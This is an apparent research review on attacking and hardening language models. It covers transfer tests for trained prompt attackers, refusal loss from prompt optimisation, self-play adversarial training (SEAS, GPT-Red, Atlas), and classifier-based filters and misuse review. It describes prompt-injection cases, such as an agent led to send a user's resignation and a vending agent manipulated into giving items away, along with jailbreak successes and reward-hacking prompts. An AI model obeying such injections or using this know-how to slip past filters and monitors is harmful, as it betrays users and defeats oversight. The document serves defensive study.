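A fair test starts by freezing the policy's weights, because if the policy keeps learning from the new target, the result combines transfer with fresh training. The new target should also be absent from every earlier stage, including the choice of which version of the policy to keep. Singhal and colleagues' results show that a target from another company is a stronger test than a larger model from the same family.

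The test also needs an untrained policy run on the same new target, to measure how much of the success there comes from training. Suppose a trained policy succeeds on 80% of goals against its training target and 72% against a new one, while the untrained policy succeeds on 60% against both. Training added 20 points on the first target and 12 on the second, so the transfer ratio is 0.6. Dividing 72% by 80% would give 0.9, because those rates include the success the policy had before training.

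The choice of baseline also affects the measured gain on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1 mini scored 24.8 points higher on tax returns with the trained advisor than with the untrained one. This is about twice the gain over no advice, because the untrained advisor lowered the model's score. Calculating the ratio of GPT-5.2's gain to GPT-4.1 mini's from this baseline would require GPT-5.2's score with the same untrained advisor.

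An attack's success rate is evidence of transfer only if it is higher than the rate of harmful answers without the attack. The image-based attacks on frontier models had a success rate of 26% on GPT-5, compared with 24% without an attack, so they made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers with the attacks (20%) than without them (30%).

Finally, a fair comparison gives the trained and untrained prompt writers the same number of attempts. On GPT-5 nano, Singhal and colleagues' prompts gained 1.2 points on average, but the best of ten gained 8.5. Users can find the best prompt only by trying all ten on the target, and an untrained writer would also score higher if it could keep the best of ten.

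Some studies of attacks already follow much of this design. Padmakumar and colleagues compared their trained attacker with the untrained one on models other than the one targeted in training. Zymet and colleagues used their small network unchanged on a second model, where it still did better than random selection. Both studies used open models as the new targets, so neither measured transfer to a closed model with its classifiers running.

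## Gradual loss of refusals as a side effect of optimising prompts

A prompt policy could weaken a target's refusals even if everyone involved has honest aims. No published study appears to have trained a prompt policy on harmless tasks and then measured whether its target still refused harmful requests. The case that refusals would weaken rests on an argument about rewards and on studies of similar systems, most of which found some loss of safety.

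### How harmless training could do it

The publisher's model, for example, must never reveal the endings of detective novels. A book club trains a prompt policy to get good answers from it about characters and settings. The judge gives 1 for a good answer and 0 for anything else, including a refusal. The model sometimes wrongly treats a question about a character as a request for the ending, and refuses.

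Suppose the policy writes two kinds of advice. With kind A, the model refuses 10 questions in 100 and answers 90. If 80% of those answers are good, A scores 72 points. Kind B is advice to answer fully, and with it the model refuses only 5 questions in 100. If 80% of the 95 answers are good, B scores 76. The answers are no better with B, but B scores higher because the model refuses less often. If each round of training makes the policy's mix of advice match the mix among the last round's successes, a policy that starts with equal shares of A and B will write 75% B after 20 rounds and 94% after 50.

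This is an improvement, because the model should have answered those five questions. But B may also make the model give away endings more often when asked, say in 2% of such requests instead of 1% with A. Nobody in the club asks for endings during training, so these leaks never lower the reward.

Other advice could recover the same five questions safely. Kind C might explain that the question is about the first chapter, which gives the model no reason to reveal an ending. C would earn the same reward as B, but training might still settle on B, because a general push to answer works on every question, while writing C requires identifying what the model misunderstood.

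### What the argument needs

Optimising prompts can reduce refusals only if the target refuses sometimes, but not always, during training, because the policy learns nothing from a group of eight refusals. Asawa and colleagues drop problems that the target never solved. Doing the same here could make the loss of refusals worse, because it would remove the questions that the target always refuses and keep those it refuses occasionally, where wording makes a difference.

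The judge must also fail to penalise harmful answers. If the training requests are all harmless, the loss of refusals has to spread from mistaken refusals to warranted ones as well. *The Safety Operator*, a 2026 paper on safety instructions, suggests that it can. Removing a safety instruction from the prompt cut mistaken refusals from 19.6% to 11.6% but raised harmful compliance (giving help that the model should have refused) from 13.8% to 26.5%. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since 31 of 65 optimised candidates reduced both kinds of error compared with the original instruction.

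### Tests before and after optimisation

Asawa and colleagues also test mathematics, translation and coding in their appendix, but not refusals. Their impact statement highlights no particular social consequence.

The closest direct test is *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4.1 rewrote its own system prompt over 50 steps to raise a judge's score. The paper tested the resulting prompts on 300 harmful requests kept out of the optimisation. When the judge scored helpfulness, the model became slightly safer, with harmful answers falling from 7% and staying at or below 5%. Safety seems to count towards this judge's helpfulness score, and GPT-4.1 added safety rules to the prompt after the first batch. With two judges that scored usefulness or correctness more narrowly, harmful answers rose from 8% to peaks of 24% and 27%.

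Those peaks are the worst results from 50 steps, so they exaggerate the change, but with 300 requests chance would explain only a few points of it. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether optimisation strengthens or weakens refusals. The experiment is weaker evidence about honest use, because all the requests used for optimisation were harmful.

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five models written instructions for tasks such as using websites. One of the five, GPT-5.4 nano, revised every model's instructions over 100 steps, using only harmless tasks, to improve success on those tasks. The models' weights never changed. Between the first and last versions of the instructions, success on harmless tasks rose by 9.6 percentage points on average. The share of harmful requests on which a model took an unsafe action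 rose by 4.9 points, and it rose in every run. All five models were fairly small, so leading models might do better.

Two larger closed models showed similar losses in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). With notes drawn from harmless web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 50% of harmful web tasks, up from 37% without the notes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23%, up from 17%. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length, the rates stayed close to those without notes, so the increase came from the content of the notes rather than the length of the prompt.

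Good advice can make a model better at harmful tasks even if it refuses just as often, and this accounts for some of the increase. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined household tasks on which the notes had turned a safe result into an unsafe one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they attributed 39% of these cases to notes that mainly helped the model format its output correctly.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured refusals directly. They used software to optimise the sequence of steps by which an open model solved coding problems. The model then refused 5.6% of harmful coding requests, down from 36.3%. The new sequence made three attempts and combined them, often choosing the most detailed. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time. Repeated attempts could therefore explain nearly all of the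 fall without any change in wording. In another experiment, lessons from fixing software bugs reduced a different model's refusals from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the text of those lessons is the more likely cause.

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found the opposite effect in open models, which became safer after handling harmless tasks earlier in the same conversation. A Llama model with 70 billion weights went from 25% safe to 86% after 20 tasks. The form of the text may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues compared full records of past tasks with instructions distilled from them, which are more like a prompt policy's advice. On household tasks, one model acted unsafely on about 71% of harmful requests with neither, about 71% with the records, and 87% with the instructions.

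### The comparison with fine-tuning

Developers can also fine-tune a model by training its weights further for a particular use. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken safety training, though less than harmful data does. Shao and colleagues later saw safety decline in models trained on tasks the models had generated themselves. A short round of extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The loss may not be inevitable, since *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more encouraging results for models that use tools.

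The comparison with fine-tuning is imperfect because a prompt policy never changes the target's weights. Fine-tuning might damage refusals accidentally, by changing weights that also serve other purposes. A prompt policy can weaken refusals only through text that the target reads. Once that text is removed, the target refuses as before. Other customers are unaffected, and the provider's classifiers keep running.

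The comparison fits the small model better, because training does change its weights. Asawa and colleagues' advisors started as general-purpose assistants, which usually have some safety training. Before training, such an advisor might answer a harmful request with advice to decline it. Training on harmless tasks could remove that behaviour, and the target would then lose a source of caution. None of these studies tested for this.

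### A test with matched requests

A useful test has to distinguish the loss of mistaken refusals, which is a gain, from the loss of warranted ones. The tester can pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one and send both to the target, with and without the trained policy. For the publisher's model, "Who is the murderer?" could be paired with "Who is the detective?" If the policy only corrects mistakes, the target will answer more of the harmless requests but no more of the harmful ones.

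As in a test of transfer, a third run with the untrained policy would show whether training caused the change. The tester should also count harmful answers separately from refusals because, as *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) points out, the two rates don't necessarily add up to 100%. In Shao and colleagues' experiment with lessons from bug fixing, refusals fell by 45 points but successful attacks rose by only 20.

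Small changes need large tests. The standard formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ without the policy and *p*₂ with it, gives the number of harmful requests needed in each arm of the test:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 1% to 2% would need 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 requests per arm, with about 23 harmful answers expected without the policy and 46 with it. A rise from 5% to 10% would need only about 430 requests per arm. Zhang and colleagues had between 65 and 150 harmful requests in each set, enough to find large effects but not a rise of one percentage point.

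Sending the same requests in both arms can reduce the number of requests needed. If the policy turned some refusals into harmful answers and no harmful answers into refusals, six such changes would be statistically significant, and about 800 requests would usually be enough to find them. Most of this reduction disappears if the target's replies vary randomly from one call to the next.

These figures also hold only for a perfect judge. If the judge caught 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the measured rates would be about 5.9% and 6.7% instead of 1% and 2%, and the test would need almost 13,000 requests per arm. Having people read the flagged replies is cheaper, since a test with 2,300 requests per arm would produce about 290 of them. The tester should also warn the provider, which might otherwise mistake thousands of harmful requests for an attack.

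### What a well-meaning developer can do

The most direct remedy is to include harmful requests in training and penalise harmful answers. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) used a similar reward to improve the code that writes a model's prompts and handles its replies. On its safety tasks, half the reward came from refusing unsafe requests and half from helping with matched harmless ones, so a system that refused either everything or nothing would score 0.5. The method reached a safety score of 0.781, compared with 0.569 for a search that considered only accuracy. The safety tests used the same kind of tasks as the search, so the improvement may not extend to other harms.

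A small penalty may not be enough if harmful answers are rare. If a tenth of the book club's training questions ask for endings, advice B still earns 0.04 more than A on each ordinary question, or 0.036 more averaged over all questions. B leads to one more leaked ending per 100 such requests, or one per 1,000 questions overall. The penalty for a leak would therefore have to be more than 36 times the reward for a good answer for A to score higher.

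With GRPO, even a penalty that large might not help. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so if the only difference within a group is whether the ending leaked, the size of the penalty cancels out. The club would need to add more requests for endings or change how it scales rewards.

The developer should also keep a set of matched requests out of training and test each new version of the policy on it. If the results influence which version the developer keeps, the developer should test the final version on a fresh set. For agents, a separate check on each action before it takes effect can limit the damage. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on one model, such a check reduced unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points. With both the instructions and the check, the model still did slightly better on harmless tasks than with neither.

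Finally, the developer can read the advice, which is usually plain text. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues used GEPA on three tasks whose rewards they had deliberately made easy to exploit. Most of the prompts that led to frequent cheating openly described how to cheat. Removing those instructions reduced the cheating and kept useful advice, although leftover phrases sometimes still encouraged cheating. The prompts did not necessarily mention bad behaviour that the model already showed without them.

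A prompt policy's advice is harder to check than a single GEPA prompt, because there is so much of it that people can read only a sample. Some harmful advice may also look harmless. A reader would notice an instruction to ignore the publisher's rules, but might see nothing wrong with an instruction to answer every question fully. Only the test with matched requests would show whether the second instruction made the model reveal more endings.

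## Training the target against a learned attacker

Unlike outsiders, a provider can change the target's weights. It can train its own attacker, collect the prompts that work and teach the target to resist them, a method called adversarial training. A fixed collection of attacks soon stops being useful, because the target learns to resist those attacks but may stay vulnerable to others. Several recent systems therefore use self-play, in which the attacker and the target train together and each adapts to the other.

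### The rules of the game

GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker model, trained mostly on prompt injections. Suppose the target is an assistant that reads its user's email. In the procedure that Wallace and colleagues describe, one round would go like this:

1. The software picks a task for the target, such as summarising the unread emails, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the target to forward a private file.
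2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the target, sees what happens and revises it. These practice attempts earn nothing.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it, with a reward of 0, if it changes anything that a real attacker could not have changed.
4. The target does its task with the injection in one of the emails.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the target forwards the file. The target earns one if it ignores the injection and finishes the summary. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

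The target has to finish the summary because an assistant that never opened an email would resist every injection. A model can likewise resist harmful requests by refusing everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested a rival defence that almost eliminated harmful answers from an open Llama model. On a standard set of harmless questions, the share the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

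In Liu and colleagues' own system, a single model plays both sides. As the attacker, it disguises harmful requests and also rewrites harmless ones so that they look suspicious. As the target, it earns one part of its reward for not giving harmful help and the other for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth one point, the rewards are:

| Request | Target's reply | Target's reward |
|---|---|---|
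| Harmful | Refuses | +2 |
| Harmful | Answers without giving harmful help | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −2 |
| Harmless | Answers | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 |

Half of the requests are harmless, so a target that refused everything would average one point, while one that always told harmless requests from harmful ones would average two. The attacker gains whatever the target loses on each part, so the game is zero-sum.

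Liu and colleagues prove that in a simpler version of the game, the target responds safely to every possible prompt at equilibrium, the point at which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. In that version, harmful answers score below zero and refusals score zero. The target can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be below zero. The attacker is already using the prompts that lower the target's score most, so no other prompt could push it below zero either. In practice, training stops well short of equilibrium, and "safely" means only that the judge doesn't rate the response as harmful.

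Other designs are not zero-sum. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses separate models for the attacker and the target and lets their rewards differ, so a developer can choose which of the target's failures the attacker is rewarded for. GPT-Red's rewards were usually unequal too. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains both sides with GRPO and, as Liu and colleagues do, includes harmless requests in the target's training.

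### Why the attacker has to keep moving

In the earlier example, attacks of kind A worked 30% of the time and attacks of kind B 20%, so the attacker settled on A. If the target learns to resist A, so that A works only 5% of the time, B becomes the better choice and training moves the attacker towards it. Wallace and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments, where the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the target learned to resist its current method, then recovered as the attacker found another.

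Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed target used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks in self-play. But self-play does not guarantee variety. Tava found that a learning target only delayed the collapse in variety, and Wallace and colleagues' early attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks when they faced a single target. Training against many targets with different weaknesses helped, because the attacker had to work out what would succeed against each one.

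Targets also seem to learn more from an attacker that keeps learning. In a controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained targets against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its prompts first, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The target that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant.

### What happened in small models

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) built an attacker and a target from the same open model, with eight billion parameters and no safety training. In each of three rounds, the attacker wrote prompts, the target replied to each several times, and a classifier marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The attacker then learned to prefer prompts that had drawn unsafe replies over those that had not, and the target learned to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones.

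On the researchers' own test set, the target's rate of unsafe answers fell from 62.2% to 7.0%, below GPT-4's 15.5%. On two outside test sets it fell to 5.1% and 2.5%, but GPT-4's rates were lower, at 1.7% and 0.5%. The target also did slightly worse on all three sets than Meta's own safety-trained version of the model. A later version of *SEAS* notes that experts had extensively red-teamed Meta's version.

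Diao and colleagues also ran every version of the attacker against every version of the target. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
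| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The target became much better at resisting attackers it had already trained against. The round-2 attacker succeeded 51.5% of the time before the target trained on its prompts and 24.9% of the time afterwards. But another round of training for the attacker raised the rate to 74.0%, higher than at the start of the game. A developer that tested the final target only against older attackers would have thought it far safer than it was. The model was small and the game was short, so the attacker's lead might not last in a longer game.

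Liu and colleagues improved the results of four open models that already had safety training by an average of 33% to 45% on harmful requests. The 95% improvement in the paper's abstract is a best case. Self-play also worked better than training on a fixed set of attacks, and the models still answered about as many harmless questions as before.

The improvement carried over only partly to attackers not used in training. Against the largest model, the success rate of an attacker that revises a single prompt after each failure fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of an attacker that works through a conversation fell only from 76% to 66%. Against the other two models, the conversational attacker succeeded 62% and 80% of the time after training. The self-play game used only single prompts, so it never trained the models against an attacker that builds up its request over several turns.

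### An attacker for the Atlas browser

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early use of a learned attacker on a commercial product. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for its user, so a successful injection could make the agent send emails or move money. OpenAI trained a frontier model with reinforcement learning to find such injections. Before committing to an attack, this model could send a draft to a simulator, which returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI expects access to these records to help its attacker stay ahead of outsiders.

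The attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and used some strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI trained the agent on attacks like these, released the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025, and strengthened the safeguards around it. It published no success rates from before or after, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. The company expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

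### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. GPT-Red trained against varied targets, including OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5.

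OpenAI made most of the practice tasks by adapting ordinary training tasks in browsing, email, programming and other software use. GPT-Red could change only a small part of each task, such as one search result or a few unimportant files. It could test its drafts on the target, and it was often given the probabilities the target assigned to each token of its reply. A small prompt policy trained by a customer would be less capable than GPT-Red and have less information about the target.

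Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human testers by rebuilding the scenarios from a 2025 contest in which the testers had tried to inject instructions into AI agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the human testers found one in 13%. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

Training explains only part of that gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 matched the human testers when it had to write an attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test and revise. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tests. On ten separate tasks of stealing data from a programming agent, the two models did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

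They also tried GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent takes orders from staff, sets prices and buys stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation in which it could watch a copy of the agent react. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. This is only one agent, though, and the simulation resembled it closely.

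### How resistant GPT-5.6 became

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI had already used GPT-Red's predecessors to help train previous models, so the full effect of learned attackers may be larger.

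The results depended on how closely the test resembled the training:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Relation to its training | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | Same attacker | 0.05% |
| Contest scenarios, attacked by GPT-Red | Same attacker, new scenarios | Under 4% |
| Attacks, datasets and programming tasks kept out of training | Stronger attacks or new kinds of task | 11% to almost 50% |
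| Human attacks from the contest, replayed | Different attackers, aimed at older models | None |

Some of the failures in the third row are probably scoring mistakes, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect result. OpenAI also made this test deliberately hard by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and testing it on the stronger half. Even so, the failure rates were hundreds of times higher than 0.05%, so the lowest figure is a poor guide to how the model would do in unfamiliar situations.

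It also leaves out indirect injections, such as the hidden line on the soup recipe page. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's August update to its safety report gave higher success rates for attacks that reach an agent through tools and outside content.

*SEAS* suggests another reason for caution. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The 0.05% is therefore like the 24.9% in Diao and colleagues' table, where the target had already learned from its attacker. There is no figure corresponding to their 74.0%, the success rate of a new attacker trained against the improved target. The contest test comes closer, because GPT-Red could revise its attacks after trying them on GPT-5.6, but its weights stayed the same. Wallace and colleagues plan to train stronger attackers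 against their more robust models, and expect each side to keep improving the other.

New kinds of attack have continued to appear. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red found injections that make an agent copy them into its emails or files, where another agent might read them. OpenAI saw this only in simulations, in which a single agent copied the text. It has made such copying an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training. The examples used models older than GPT-5.6, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 would resist.

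### Injections and harmful requests

GPT-Red trained mostly on injections, although some of its training rewarded it for getting harmful answers. Wallace and colleagues say it trained less on jailbreaks, long conversations and images. Resisting an injection depends on identifying whose instructions to follow, while resisting a jailbreak depends on identifying which requests are harmful, so training on one may not help much with the other.

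A model can be very resistant to one learned attacker and still be very weak against others. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all but one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it refused only about a tenth of the biology prompts that other attacker models wrote.

Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused nearly all of the same prompts, even though half came from an attacker it had not trained against. OpenAI also reports that Astra responds more safely than Sol to difficult requests from real users and human red-teamers, with fewer unnecessary refusals. This is good evidence that training can strengthen refusals against more than one source of attack. But the biology prompts were written for older models, and an attacker that could learn from Astra's own replies would be a harder test.

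Tests of other companies' models also suggest that persistence and adaptation matter. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes an experiment in which people emailed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, which he sees as a sign that the developers' training has made injections much harder. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of automated attacks limited to 150 queries each, but only 66% when attacks were allowed the most queries.

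None of this shows how a cheap trained attacker would do against a current OpenAI model. RL-Hammer's 72% success rate was against GPT-5, which came out before OpenAI began using GPT-Red's predecessors in training. A small attacker would probably do worse than GPT-Red against GPT-5.6, since it is less capable and sees less of the target. It might still find a weakness that GPT-Red never tried to exploit.

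### Refusals and secrecy

OpenAI acknowledges that a model can look safer by refusing more or doing less. It says it checked GPT-5.6 for this with tests of general ability and unnecessary refusals, and found normal abilities unaffected. It has not published the results of the refusal tests, so its claim is harder to assess than those of the academic studies. Diao and colleagues, for example, reported that unnecessary refusals stayed about level on one test of harmless prompts and fell on another.

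OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) presents it as too dangerous to release. OpenAI says that keeping GPT-Red separate from its products keeps the malicious skills it learned away from attackers. *SEAS* gives some support to this concern. Its attacker trained only against a small open model, but its success rate against GPT-4 rose from 16% to 66%.

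In Liu and colleagues' design, the same weights learn to attack and to defend, so anyone who obtained the model for its improved refusals would presumably get a trained attacker as well. Using separate models avoids this problem, and OpenAI can sell access to GPT-5.6 without giving anyone GPT-Red. Without access to GPT-Red, however, outside researchers can't repeat the company's tests, and other developers can't use it to look for the same weaknesses in their own models.

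## Filters, monitoring and account limits on the provider's side

A provider can change the target model through adversarial training, and it can also interfere with the attacker's training without changing the model. A prompt policy improves only if its rewards distinguish better prompts from worse ones, it gets enough attempts, and the attacker's account stays open until training ends. Filters mainly affect the rewards, rate limits cap the number of attempts, and reviews of stored conversations can lead the provider to close the account.

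### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's main filters for blocking help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are called Constitutional Classifiers. Their training starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. For example, the rules permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic has Claude write many prompts and replies for each category in the rules, then translates them into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains the classifiers on this material and on a fixed set of harmless questions, which help limit false alarms. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

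The 2025 system used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply as the target generated it. The second could stop the reply partway. According to Anthropic, this output classifier stopped many common jailbreaks, and the input classifier caught prompts designed to get harmful text past the output classifier.

A filter can stop most attacks and still leave a prompt policy plenty to learn from, although the policy learns nothing from a group of prompts if the classifiers block them all. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 70% of groups of eight would contain both a success and a failure at the 86% rate, and about 30% would at the 4.4% rate. The classifiers would have stopped 95% of the successful jailbreaks but removed only a little over half of the useful groups.

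The classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant increase in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

### The bounty programmes

Before that test, Anthropic had offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for an earlier prototype, meaning a single technique that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so this result is a poor guide to how well the next version resists jailbreaks.

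The improved version faced a public challenge in February 2025, in which participants tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's technique was a borderline case. By then, the 339 participants who had passed at least one question had held more than 300,000 chats with the system.

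Anthropic points out that participants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. The grader would matter more to a prompt policy, because it could serve as the judge. It compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon has no such answer to compare with, and could find out whether the instructions were right only by following them. A judge without a reference answer might reward answers that sound confident but are wrong. This obstacle is much smaller in cybersecurity, where an attacker can run code and see whether it works.

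### Reading both sides of a conversation

Further testing showed that some attacks succeeded because the prompt and the reply each looked harmless when read separately. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes how the company responded by building a classifier that reads the two together. This took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, so the company put a classifier that needs little compute in front of one that needs more. The first can flag harmless exchanges fairly often, because a flag only sends the exchange to the second for a closer look.

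In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the target already computes internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. During a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. Anthropic found that the mistakes these two made were more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers, and that the combination worked better.

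The table compares the versions. A serious flaw is an attack that got the model to give harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions.

| Version | Running cost, relative to the old pair | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
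| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because serious flaws were so rare. At the rate for the version without a probe, testers would expect to find 1.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is no evidence that the probe improved security. Even at the rate for the old pair, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 2025's 0.38% to the final version's 0.05%. Compared with the old pair in the table, the fall is about a third.

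No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage version. Specialists outside the programme did find some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in its announcement *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had defeated both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had already found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that 12 published defences, most of which had looked strong in their original tests, failed against attacks adapted to them. A figure such as 4.4% therefore applies only to the prompts in the test, and an attacker that learns from its failures may do much better.

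Filters also catch only what passes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on the platforms where the company collects human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside vendors that vetted them lacked adequate screening.

### The filters on Claude Fable 5

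Few honest customers need detailed help with biological weapons, so a strict filter on that subject inconveniences few people. Cybersecurity is harder, because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
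| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing updates, studying malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's estimate that under 5% of sessions triggered the fallback to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

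Blocking part of the third category makes a prompt policy harder to train, because the stronger model answers only prompts that look clearly harmless. It also frustrates defenders, a problem Anthropic has since reduced. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. More accurate classifiers could reduce blocking without weakening the safeguards, but the drop alone doesn't show that this happened, because a looser filter would also block fewer requests.

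### Review after the reply

A visible block helps train a prompt policy to avoid the filter, because training favours the prompts that got through. A provider can instead let the reply through and review the conversation afterwards, so that the attacker's rewards contain no information about the review.

Anthropic has used a method of this kind since June 2026. According to *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the software adds a short instruction after each reply for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude's output indicates whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason. This exchange is hidden from the user and does not become part of the conversation. The software can reuse the computation Claude has just done to process the conversation.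 Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they would not reveal a kind of harm that both missed.

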